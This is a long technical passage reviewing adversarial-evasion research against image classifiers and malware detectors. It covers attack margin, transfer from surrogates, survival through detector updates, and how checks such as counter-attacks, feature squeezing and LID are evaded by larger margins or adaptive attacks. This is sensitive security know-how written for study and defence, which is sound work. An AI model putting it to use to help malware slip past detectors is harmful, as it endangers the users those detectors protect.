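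To keep the attack near real data, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards closeness to legitimate examples. With ŝ for the score of the real detector or a surrogate, and x₁ to xₙ for the legitimate examples, the attack minimises

$$\hat{s}(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

within the same maximum distance from the original. The function k is largest when x coincides with a legitimate example and falls off with distance, and h sets how quickly it falls. The sum is therefore high where legitimate examples are common. The weight λ sets how much of the fastest descent the attacker gives up to get there. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

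The first test used a linear detector that separates images of the digit 3 from images of 7. The budget allowed a total change of 5,000 gray levels across 784 pixels, and the attack used all of it in 500 steps of 10. With λ at 0, the altered 3 evaded reliably but only weakly resembled a 7. With λ at 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Because the linear detector was easy to evade without the λ term, the term only slowed the attack.

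For detectors of malicious PDF files, its value depended on the model. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, described by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any.

With λ at 0, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), which scores a file by a weighted sum. Further additions only increased the margin. The neural networks' scores were nearly flat away from the boundary, so for most malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps without evading detection. This made the networks appear much harder to evade.

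With λ at 500, attacks on the linear SVM succeeded less often for the same number of additions, because the route was less direct, but attacks on the neural networks and an SVM with a curved boundary succeeded more often. Much of the networks' apparent strength had come from the attack getting stuck where the score gave it almost no direction to follow, and the legitimate examples provided one.

Pushing further can also take an input out of an empty region, where there are no training examples nearby. Biggio and Roli describe an attack on a robot's vision system, which sorts images into 28 kinds of object using features computed by a neural network. A defence that rejected images whose features lay far from all the training examples worked only against small changes. As the permitted change grew, the altered images acquired features that the defence could not tell apart from those of the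 target class, although the pictures still looked nothing like it.

### What a larger margin costs on Android

Changing an image more than evasion requires seems to take little effort, because another gradient step takes a fraction of a second and the result is still an image. Extra changes to a program, however, can break it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) compared low-margin and high-margin attacks on real Android malware, and its figures allow an estimate of what the extra margin requires.

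The attacks targeted two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear SVM that scores an app by the features it contains, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that caps the weight of every feature, so an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about the detector but could only add features to an app.

Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They counted an app as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they left out apps with one to three detections. They trained on a random 66% of the apps and tested on the rest, so training and test apps came from the same period. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, the attack used only those the detector had caught, which were 5,330 for the SVM and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

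The low-confidence attack added features until the score just crossed the boundary, while the high-confidence attack continued until the app scored like a typical benign one. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the margin at a level set by the scores of 25% of the benign apps, within the middle half of the benign range. They reasoned that further changes would be unnecessary and could only make the app more suspicious or more likely to break. Their high-confidence attack therefore resembles a Carlini–Wagner attack with a moderate κ more than an attack that uses its whole budget.

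| Detector | Setting | Malicious apps attacked | Generated without errors | Evasion among those generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| SVM | High confidence | 5,330 | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps that the software failed to generate. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of detectors that resist added content, cites the attack as producing an evasive variant of every sample, which is true only if those apps are excluded. If failed generations count as failed attacks, the larger margin lowered the success rate by 4.5 percentage points against the SVM and by 7.1 against Sec-SVM.

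Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, so a better tool might remove most of the difference. Still, the pattern fits their worry about surplus changes, because the failure rate rose with the required margin on both detectors and was higher on the detector that requires more changes.

It is less clear how many features the extra margin required. For each of the four settings, Pierazzi and colleagues plot the distribution of the number of added features, out of 10,000 possible, but don't give the average. They do say that evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, which is more than evading the plain SVM takes.

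Even after the additions, the vast majority of evasive apps in every setting stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps on the statistics that Pierazzi and colleagues checked. Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM tended towards the upper end of that range. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a qualitative check, because an anomaly in one statistic isn't enough to show that an app is malicious.

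These attacks work only if adding features can lower the score. In a monotonic detector, an addition can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so an attacker who can't remove features gains no margin by adding more. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and an average loss of 13% in detection rate.

The extra margin brought no additional evasions against the two detectors attacked in the experiment, because every app that the software managed to generate evaded detection in both settings. Seeking that margin caused more generations to fail, and it could benefit the attacker only if the detector later changed, which the experiment didn't test.

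## Whether an evasion survives a different or updated detector

Extra margin becomes useful when the defender changes the threshold or retrains the model, or when the attacker prepared the input on a surrogate.

### A stricter threshold and a retrained model

Suppose the defender in the linear example, where the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂, lowers the threshold from 0 to −2, accepting more false alarms. The detector now catches the input from the smallest-change attack, which scores 0, but still misses the input from the whole-budget attack, which scores −5.

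If only the threshold changes, an input's score stays the same, so its margin determines exactly whether it still evades the detector. An input survives a threshold drop of 2 if its margin was at least 2. This holds for neural networks as well as linear detectors. The size of the change to the input predicts survival less well. The attack that altered only the second feature moved the input by 2.5, and the stricter boundary is only 2.4 from the original input, but the detector still catches the altered input because its score of 0 is above the lowered threshold.

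Retraining changes the scores themselves. Suppose the new weights are (4, 3) and the detector also subtracts 1, so that the original input (2, 1) still scores 10 and is still 2 units from the boundary. A change of 2 in the old direction now leaves a score of 0.4, and the detector catches the input. A change of 3 leaves a score of −4.4, and the input still evades the detector.

| Attack on the original detector | Size of change | Original score | With the threshold at −2 | Score after retraining | After retraining |
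|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that evades | 2 | 0 | Caught | 0.4 | Caught |
| Straight towards the boundary, halting on success | 2.25 | −1.25 | Caught | −0.8 | Evades |
| Second feature only, halting on success | 2.5 | 0 | Caught | 2.5 | Caught |
| Whole budget, straight towards the boundary | 3 | −5 | Evades | −4.4 | Evades |

The second attack's accidental overshoot is enough to survive this retraining, though not the stricter threshold.

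### How far the boundary can turn

Let w′ be the weights of the updated detector, s′ its score and τ′ its threshold. Suppose the attacker's change has length r and makes an angle θ with the shortest path to the new boundary. Only the part of the change along that path lowers the score, so the altered input scores

$$s'(x)-\|w'\|\,r\cos\theta .$$

The input evades if this is below τ′. Rearranging gives the condition

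$$r\cos\theta>\frac{s'(x)-\tau'}{\|w'\|},$$

where the right-hand side is the distance d′ from the original input to the new boundary. In the example, d′ is 2 and the angle between the old and new weights is about 16 degrees, with a cosine of 0.96. A change in the old direction therefore has to be longer than 2/0.96, or about 2.08.

With a change of length 3, cos θ must exceed 2/3, so the evasion survives any rotation of less than about 48 degrees. The limit is about 27 degrees for a change of length 2.25 and 60 degrees for a change of length 4. Each further unit of length adds fewer degrees, and no length is enough at 90 degrees.

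Whether an evasion survives depends on the length of the change relative to the input's distance from the new boundary. Suppose a second input scores 14 on both the old and the new detector, so it is 2.8 from each boundary, compared with 2 for the first input. A change of length 3 then survives only if the boundary rotates by less than about 21 degrees. If retraining moves the boundary more than 3 units from the original input, no change of length 3 survives, whatever its direction.

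In a neural network this is only a local approximation, because the boundary can curve and retraining can remove a whole accepted region. If retraining closes the narrow accepted pocket in the earlier one-feature example, the detector catches the input with the larger margin rather than the one with the smaller margin.

### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker who works on a surrogate faces the same geometric problem even before the defender updates the detector. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose which direction to move the input, but moving it that way may not evade the real detector.

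Demontis and colleagues derived a bound on how well such an attack can do. They measure transfer by the real detector's loss on the altered input. For a flagged input, their loss is simply the score with its sign reversed, so a higher loss means a lower score. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, an attack with an L2 budget ε that follows the surrogate's gradient ∇ℓ̂ raises the real detector's loss by

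$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}^{\top}\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat{\ell}\|_2}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is what the attacker would achieve with full knowledge of the real detector. The ratio of the two sides is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. In the linear example, the surrogate has weights (3, 4) and the real detector has weights (4, 3), so a budget of 3 lowers the real detector's score by 3 × 0.96 × 5 = 14.4, from 10 to −4.4. This is the survival rule with the surrogate in place of the old detector.

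The bound shows that the attacker can compensate for a poorly aligned surrogate with a larger budget, as long as the surrogate's gradient points broadly the same way as the detector's. It also shows that a detector with a small gradient is harder to evade, whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on detectors trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they used 5,900 images to train the real detector, up to 5,900 others to train the surrogate, and 1,000 for testing. They trained a more complex and a less complex version of each kind of model. For neural networks, for example, the less complex version had a penalty on large weights.

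The less complex surrogates worked better for the attacker on average. With a complex surrogate, training on a different sample of images can substantially change the loss that the attacker tries to raise. The attacker may then find an input that works only because of quirks in one training set. Simpler surrogates have smoother and more stable losses, and their gradients align better with the real detector's. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data produced attacks that transferred about as well.

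The tests used L2 budgets of 1, 2 and 5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The advantage of simple surrogates was clearest at a budget of 2, perhaps because most attacks fail at 1 and most succeed at 5. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were easy to evade even with small budgets. One tree branched on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

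In Demontis and colleagues' Android malware experiments, the attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps, and the detectors wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps. Attacks built on simple surrogates again transferred better, but random forests were much harder to evade than they had been on digits. An attack that changes only a few features is unlikely to affect every tree, whereas the L2 attack on digits altered nearly every pixel.

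The paper states that higher-confidence attacks transfer better, but it cites earlier work for this and did not test it. All its evasion attacks maximized the margin within the budget, so there was no minimum-distance attack for comparison. The experiments show which surrogates an attacker should prefer at a given budget, but not how much transferability the attacker loses by stopping at the first success.

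They observe that evading a simple surrogate at all takes a larger change than evading a complex one. An attacker who stops at the first success on a simple surrogate will therefore have changed the input more, which may help the input evade the real detector.

### Raising κ

Direct evidence that margin helps transfer goes back to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. They attacked one network, raising the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40, and tested the altered images on the other. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%.

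Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a second network trained by defensive distillation. The attacks transferred to this network too, but their success rate reached 100% only at a κ of 40. Carlini and Wagner don't give a reason, but the survival rule suggests a partial explanation. Crossing the boundary of a distilled digit network takes a somewhat larger change on average, so an image prepared on an ordinary network had to be changed more to evade the distilled one.

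A κ of 20 is far larger than an ordinary network's typical raw scores, so an attacker who wants near-certain transfer may need a margin well beyond what ordinary images have. This value came from small networks on an easy task, so it is weak evidence of the margin needed against current detectors.

The experiment also doesn't show why the images transferred, because raising κ increases both the margin and the size of the change to the image. By the survival rule, the added length makes an evasion tolerate more rotation. To separate the two effects, a tester would need images changed by the same amount but with different margins.

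This matters little to an attacker without a strict perturbation budget, because raising κ works either way. But an attacker with a fixed budget can't keep enlarging the change, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would gain by using the same budget better.

### Replacing the models on purpose

A defender can change models regularly so that old evasions stop working. In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) tested such a system on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. It used five pools of ten networks and switched to the next pool after 1,000 queries. To make each network, they added random noise to the weights of a common base network and retrained the result on rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed images. They also trained some networks on attacked images.

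To see whether old evasions still worked, the researchers attacked the first pool with SPSA, an attack that uses many queries to estimate which changes help. They then submitted the same altered images to the other four pools. On average, about 87% of the previously successful attacks failed on MNIST, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10.

Amich and colleagues kept one L∞ bound of 0.3 throughout, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and didn't vary the margin. That bound is about 77 gray levels, nearly ten times the budget of 8 that Mura and colleagues used to compare attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the smallest successful changes were also about eight times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on digits. So the same bound may have let the CIFAR-10 attacks go much further past the boundary, relative to its distance, which would make them more likely to survive.

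The two percentages may also be less reliable than they seem. On MNIST, the system still labelled at least 98% of the images altered by SPSA correctly, so the 87% is probably based on few successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, it mislabelled 17% to 21% of ordinary photographs and 25% to 30% of altered ones. Amich and colleagues count any altered image with a wrong label as a success when they calculate transfer between networks. If they did the same here, many of the surviving CIFAR-10 evasions could be photographs that the networks would have mislabelled anyway.

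Another of their tests comes closer to comparing the two strategies. They attacked the base network and submitted the altered images to a pool of four networks derived from it, none trained on attacked images. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change, reduced the base network's accuracy to 0%, but the pool labelled about 91% of the same images correctly. With the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of the full permitted size, accuracy was 10% for the base network and only about 18% for the pool.

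So most of the small changes failed against slightly different networks, while most of the large ones still worked. But this comparison, too, doesn't separate the effect of margin from that of size. A step of 0.3 in each of a digit's 784 pixels has an L2 length of up to 8.4, several times the changes that Carlini and Wagner reported for digits. The result is good evidence that larger changes are more likely to survive, but weaker evidence that a larger margin would help at the same size.

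Attacks transferred slightly less often when the networks were trained on different data. When the MNIST networks were retrained on the same images, 88% of successful fast-gradient attacks on one network also fooled another. The share fell to 80% when the images were transformed differently for each network. For SPSA attacks, it fell from 52% to 40% on MNIST and from 84% to 78% on CIFAR-10.

### Evasions followed through updates since 2025

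More recent studies have tested systems in use or followed the same altered inputs through a series of updates. In *Breaking the Black Box* (2026), modified malware initially evaded eleven commercial and open-source antivirus products at an average rate of 83.78%. Seven of the products could be retested with the same files over the next seven months, and the average evasion rate fell by only 7.26 percentage points. The largest falls were 16.08 points for Windows Defender and 14.20 for ClamAV.

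The modifications averaged only 3.22% of the file, so an evasion can last without a large change. The experiment used only the products' verdicts, not their scores, so it doesn't show whether a larger margin would have helped. The files also stayed in isolated environments, so the updates were probably not a response to them. Retraining on captured attacks can have a stronger effect. In *NetGuise* (2026), one round of retraining cut an older traffic attack's evasion rate from 18.4% to 8.2%.

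Retraining a model in the same way can be enough to undo many evasions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a network that Gmail uses to identify file types and send each file to a suitable malware scanner. With access to Magika's exact parameters, they could make it misidentify 90% of files by changing 10 bytes in each. Changing 10 bytes worked on only 35% of files when they prepared the attack on a network trained from a different random starting point.

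An attacker can make up for this by changing more bytes, but Nasr and colleagues also found that preparing the attack on several networks at once let it succeed with fewer changed bytes. The linear example shows why this can be more efficient than pushing further past one boundary. Suppose the attacker has two surrogates, with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3), and the input is 2 units from each boundary. A change aimed halfway between the two directions evades both surrogates once it is longer than about 2.02, whereas a change aimed straight at one boundary must be longer than about 2.08 to evade both.

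Gmail's eventual defence scrambles the input bytes with a secret key before the network processes them, instead of only retraining the network. A direction of change that worked against the public model is therefore of little use against the private one. In tests, an attacker who trained 512 substitute networks and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still work against the deployed system.

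The closest thing to a controlled test of how far to push an input comes from image classifiers that learn new classes over time. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with a network that recognized 10 classes and updated it nine times, adding 10 classes each time. They designed a single change that could be added to any image to make the first network classify it as a skyscraper. They then tested the same change on every later version.

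| L∞ budget (gray levels) | Average success across all ten versions |
|---|---|
| 16 | 54.15% |
| 24 | 68.48% |
| 32 | 77.37% |

Larger budgets gave higher success, but these averages include the first network, before any update. Some of the improvement may come from fooling that network more often rather than surviving updates more often. Skyscraper was also one of the easier targets. At 32 gray levels, average success over ten target classes was about 50%, and for "cloud" it was 18%.

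The direction of the change mattered at least as much as its size. With the budget still at 32 gray levels, an attack that followed only the first network's gradients averaged 21.64% on the same dataset. Liu and colleagues raised this to 50.07%, mainly by also using a public model trained on images and text to make the altered images resemble the target class more generally. This is related to the mimicry term of Biggio and colleagues, which keeps an evasive input close to legitimate examples.

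How the defender updated the network also made a large difference. A standard gradient attack had an average success rate of 44.17% against networks updated with a method that preserves much of what the old network had learned, but only 7.29% against networks that simply trained on the new classes. Few defenders would want this protection, though, because the latter networks had lost so much of what the old network had learned that they labelled only 26% of ordinary images correctly.

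*More Is Never Less* retrains malware detectors every month for 30 months, but each month the attacker alters malware that the current detector has just caught. The results show how easily an attacker can produce new evasions after an update, not whether the old ones still work. *REPLICANT* (2026) uses the same attack method over three years but apparently not the same altered files, so it does not seem to test old evasions either.

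*REPLICANT* also shows that an update can help the attacker. When the attacker knew the detector fully, the average evasion rate over the period was 0.1% for a detector trained on attacked files. The rate rose to 19.4% when the defender also updated the detector regularly with newly labelled files but added no new attacks. An input that fails today may therefore succeed after a routine update, and a study that follows only successful evasions would miss this.

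None of these studies varies the margin while keeping the size of the change fixed. A controlled test would make several altered copies of each original file, with changes of equal size but different margins on the current detector. It would then submit those copies, without further changes, to each later version of the detector. The test would also need a detector that reports scores, which many commercial products don't.

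## Detectors that catch inputs close to the boundary

An attacker who makes the smallest change that evades the detector leaves the input right at the boundary, where an equally small change in the opposite direction gets it flagged again. Ordinary inputs usually lie farther from the boundary. In the linear example, a harmless input at (−1, −1) scores −7, so it is 1.4 units away.

A defender can add a second check that flags any accepted input within, say, 0.5 units of the boundary. This check catches the smallest-change attack, the attack that altered only the second feature, and the attack that stopped early, 0.25 units past the boundary. It misses the attack that spent its whole budget, which ended 1 unit past the boundary.

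### Attacking the input a second time

The defender of a neural network has to estimate how far each input is from the boundary, and can do this by running a minimum-distance attack on every incoming image and recording how large a change it takes to alter the classifier's decision. If a tiny change is enough, someone has probably attacked the image already. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, credit Worzyk and Kramer with this idea and prove that it works against the Carlini–Wagner attack if the attacker runs the attack for long enough.

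The proof covers the L2 version of the attack with κ = 0, on networks built from ReLU units. These networks divide the space of images into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and their raw scores are linear within each region. Inside the wrong class, the attack's penalty is zero, so the attack always moves the image back towards the original and can't converge there. If the attack succeeds and converges, it must converge to a point x* on the boundary.

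A real attack stops after some number of iterations k, at a point xₖ that is less than some distance ρ from x*. According to the theorem, a counter-attack that starts from xₖ never gets further than 3ρ from x*. Whenever it is between 2ρ and 3ρ away, its next step brings it closer. By the triangle inequality, the counter-attack's total change is then at most

$$3\rho+\rho=4\rho .$$

As k grows, ρ shrinks towards zero, and so does the change the counter-attack needs. An ordinary image almost never lies exactly on the boundary, so its distance stays above zero. In the limit, the counter-attack separates attacked images from ordinary ones perfectly.

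The proof depends on several conditions. Every point within 3ρ of x* must lie in one of the linear regions that meet at x*. The penalty's gradient must not be zero in those regions, and no border between regions may coincide with the decision boundary. The counter-attack must start with a small enough step, give enough weight to crossing the boundary, and stop at its first crossing, so it is itself an early-stopped attack. Rottmann and colleagues expect the conditions on gradients and borders to hold for almost any normally trained network, but they could check the geometry only for a network with two inputs. The proof also doesn't establish how many iterations make an attack detectable.

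They measured the separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of attacked images that a check catches against the share of ordinary images that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. Here the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image needs a smaller counter-attack than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

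On the two-input network, which classified points from two interlocking crescents, the AUROC rose to 100% as the first attack ran for more iterations, up to 2,048. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10 photographs. Running the attack longer to shrink the change therefore makes the image easier to detect.

With 1,000 iterations for each attack, detecting an L2 attack with an L2 counter-attack gave an AUROC of 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet. Rottmann and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 99.73% on the two datasets, but that figure comes only from ImageNet, with an L∞ attack followed by an L0 counter-attack. The same combination gave the best CIFAR-10 result, 99.64%. The lowest AUROC was 89.23%, for an L0 attack followed by an L∞ counter-attack on CIFAR-10.

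At one threshold, the L2 check caught 4,817 of 5,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 208 of 5,000 ordinary ones. If one incoming image in 1,000 were an attack, a defender using this check would get about 43 false alarms for every attack caught. Running a Carlini–Wagner attack on every image also takes a lot of computation.

The counter-attack often also recovers the original label, as it did for 99.94% of the L2-attacked CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the ImageNet ones. On CIFAR-10, the share dropped to 73.32% when the first attack targeted a particular wrong class, because the nearest boundary may then lead to a third class. The check still detected these targeted images more easily than untargeted ones.

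An attack that overshoots the boundary may escape this kind of detector. In the earlier example with the score 1 − x², DeepFool overshot to x = 2.125, more than a unit past the boundary, so a counter-attack would reveal nothing unusual. Rottmann and colleagues note that counter-attacks work best on efficient attacks. They suggest that other methods might catch less efficient attacks, because the changes those attacks make tend to be easier to see.

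An attacker can also overshoot on purpose. With κ = 2.5 in the linear example, the Carlini–Wagner attack changes the input by 2.5 units instead of 2 and ends 0.5 units past the boundary, which is enough to satisfy the check described above. Rottmann and colleagues left margins above zero to future work. They expected some trace of the attack's efficiency to remain, but their theorem does not support this because it relies on the attack ending at the boundary.

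### Disturbing the input slightly

Feature squeezing is a much cheaper check. The defender simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and compares the classifier's output before and after. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, measure the disagreement as

$$D(x)=\|p(x)-p(\tilde{x})\|_1,$$

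where x̃ is the squeezed image and p lists the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class. An ordinary image should get nearly the same probabilities both times. An image balanced on the boundary may fall back into its original class.

Xu and colleagues built a detector that smooths each image by replacing every pixel with the median of a 2×2 window. On handwritten digits, it caught 99.3% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.3% but wrongly flagged 20.3%. They attribute these false alarms to a weak classifier whose predictions were unstable even for ordinary photographs. They also say the detector succeeded partly because the attacks try to change each image as little as possible. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the smoothing.

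Extra margin weakens the check, and the effect is easy to calculate for a two-class detector. Suppose squeezing raises the score by 1, towards being flagged. At a margin of 0, the probability of acceptance falls from 50% to 27%, and the disagreement D is 0.46. At a margin of 5, the same change in score lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%, and D is 0.02, about 20 times smaller.

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on 100 images from each dataset. The check now combined several squeezers and took the largest disagreement, with thresholds set to flag fewer than 5% of ordinary images. The attacks used no information about the squeezers. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Sharma and Chen raised κ, starting from the value of 10 that the check's designers had used.

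| Dataset | κ | Images that fooled the classifier and evaded the check | Mean L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

These figures are for untargeted attacks. On the digits, a margin of κ = 10 was too small, and every image prepared with it failed to evade the check. On CIFAR-10, raising the success rate from 96% to 100% doubled the average change. Attacks aimed at the least likely class needed more margin. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded 6% of the time at κ = 30 and 94% of the time at κ = 50.

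Factors other than margin also affect whether an attack evades the check. An attack that also keeps the L1 change small evaded it on 80% of digits with a mean L2 change of 2.77, while the Carlini–Wagner attack evaded it on 64% with a mean L2 change of 3.02. An iterated fast gradient attack with a fixed L∞ budget of about 18 gray levels evaded the check on every CIFAR-10 image, with a mean L2 change of 1.83. On digits, the same attack needed a budget of 90% of the full pixel range, and the alterations were obvious.

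In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) compared their detector with feature squeezing at a false alarm rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught all the images from the minimum-distance Carlini–Wagner attack with κ at its default of 0, but only 69% of those from projected gradient descent and 33% of those from the fast gradient sign method, both of which spend a fixed budget. The gap was similar for traffic signs and faces, but on digits feature squeezing caught at least 94% of the images from every attack. An attacker who spends a fixed budget can therefore evade feature squeezing fairly often without knowing that it is in use.

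An attacker who does know about the detector doesn't need to rely on margin. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) prepared each image against the plain classifier and the smoothed version at the same time, and kept only results with a low disagreement score. The attack succeeded on every image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.60, and the attacked images had a mean disagreement of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals. On digits, the average change was 4.76, larger than any in the table above, although the two studies used different attack procedures and thresholds.

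A larger κ helps an attack evade feature squeezing because it happens to make the classifier's output more stable. An adaptive attack can optimize for that stability directly, and on colour photographs this seems to require little extra distortion.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Other checks compare an image with its neighbours in the network's internal layers. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances to these neighbours to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around the image. Attacked images often have different LID values from ordinary ones.

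Shan and colleagues tested LID on four networks, which classified digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs and faces. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught between 81% and 91% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. When they raised κ to 50, detection fell below 2% on all four networks.

That is less than the share of ordinary images that LID flags by mistake. At κ = 50 the attacked images looked less suspicious than ordinary ones, which a two-sided test might exploit. Shan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to tune LID carefully, but they cite earlier work that found the same weakness.

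LID also caught 89% to 100% of images from projected gradient descent, which keeps changing an image after the first success, so treating LID as a measure of distance to the boundary would be too simple. The comparison doesn't give those images' margins, so they may have been much smaller than 50, or LID may respond to something about the direction of the change that a high κ removes.

### Attacked images that lie further out than ordinary ones

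In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) found that attacked images were, on average, farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for natural ones. They measured it with DeepFool, followed by a binary search to locate the crossing precisely.

The choice of attack can explain the difference. Roth and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which doesn't stop at the boundary, with 20 steps and an L∞ budget of 8 gray levels. They chose the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded on almost every image, so the easier images could be changed more than necessary. On average, the classifier's decision changed 43% of the way along the straight line from the original image to the attacked one, so more than half the change came after the image crossed the boundary.

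If distance grew evenly along that line, the attacked image would end up 57/43, or about 1.3, times as far from the boundary as the original. The measured ratio is 0.37/0.27, or about 1.4. The agreement may be partly luck, because the attack didn't take the shortest L2 route. Changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gray levels moves it an L2 distance of 1.74, so an attack that did this would travel about 1 unit after crossing the boundary. The nearest boundary was only 0.37 away, so another part of it must have been closer than the part the attack had crossed.

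A Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 on the same network would have left the images almost on the boundary, as in the tests by Rottmann and colleagues. The two findings don't conflict, but a defender who adopts a counter-attack check because of its high AUROC would be defending only against attackers who stop near the boundary. In Roth and colleagues' test, natural images were on average more suspicious by that measure than adversarial ones.

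Roth and colleagues took the result to mean that something other than distance must make attacked images detectable. Their check adds random noise to an image and measures how the raw scores change. The scores tend not to drift in any particular direction for an ordinary image, but for an attacked image they tend to drift back towards the original class, because the image is still much closer to its original than to any other image. With the L∞ attack, the distance to the original was on average 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image.

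On the seven-layer network, the check caught 95.0% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of ordinary ones. It also caught 91.6% of images from a Carlini–Wagner attack, at a higher false alarm rate of 4.8%. Spending the whole budget therefore doesn't protect an attacker from every test that disturbs the input. The attacker needs an input that still evades the detector when disturbed in many directions, and a long push in one direction doesn't guarantee that.

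Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the check and designed each change to work on average across 100 noisy copies of the image. The detection rate on the seven-layer network fell to 75.5%, and the check wrongly flagged 2.8% of ordinary images. They were testing their own defence, so a more determined attacker might do better.

### Requiring a margin before acceptance

A defender can refuse any input that the model doesn't accept confidently, without looking for signs of an attack. If the defender requires a margin of at least m, an attacker looking for the smallest change faces the same problem as in a Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = m. The attacker now needs this margin to evade the detector. For a detector with only two outcomes, the rule is the same as lowering the threshold from τ to τ − m, and it causes the same increase in false alarms.

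In the linear example, requiring a margin of m raises the smallest change to 2 + m/5. If the detector converts its score to a probability in the standard way, requiring 99% confidence means a margin of about 4.6 and a change of 2.92, which is still within an attacker's budget of 3. Requiring 99.9% means a margin of 6.9 and a change of 3.38, which exceeds it. A confidence threshold offers little protection when the model is confident about nearly everything. If the scores were ten times as large, requiring 99.9% confidence would add less than 0.14 to the change.

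An attacker who knows m can still stop at the first input that meets it, but one who must guess m has a reason to use the whole budget.

He and colleagues tested a version of this idea on images of digits. The defence, by Abbasi and Gagné, combines a general classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the ten digits. Its confidence is the winning digit's share of the votes, so a defender can reject images on which the classifiers disagree. He and colleagues looked for images that had the highest possible confidence, meaning that the general classifier and every relevant specialist voted for the same randomly chosen wrong digit.

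He and colleagues succeeded on every image. The average L2 change was 2.50, which they report as 81.2% more than is needed to fool an ordinary classifier. That percentage matches a baseline of 1.38 from their squeezing experiments, which apparently allowed any wrong class. If they used that baseline, part of the increase came from having to reach a particular digit. The average was only 1.86 for 33 images whose target was a digit that classifiers under attack commonly confuse with the original. The defence forced larger changes, but they considered the altered digits barely distorted.

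### Certificates for the wrong answer

Attacks like DeepFool only estimate an input's distance to the boundary, whereas a robustness certificate guarantees a certified radius, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines as the largest radius within which the prediction provably can't change. A large radius isn't necessarily evidence that an input is genuine.

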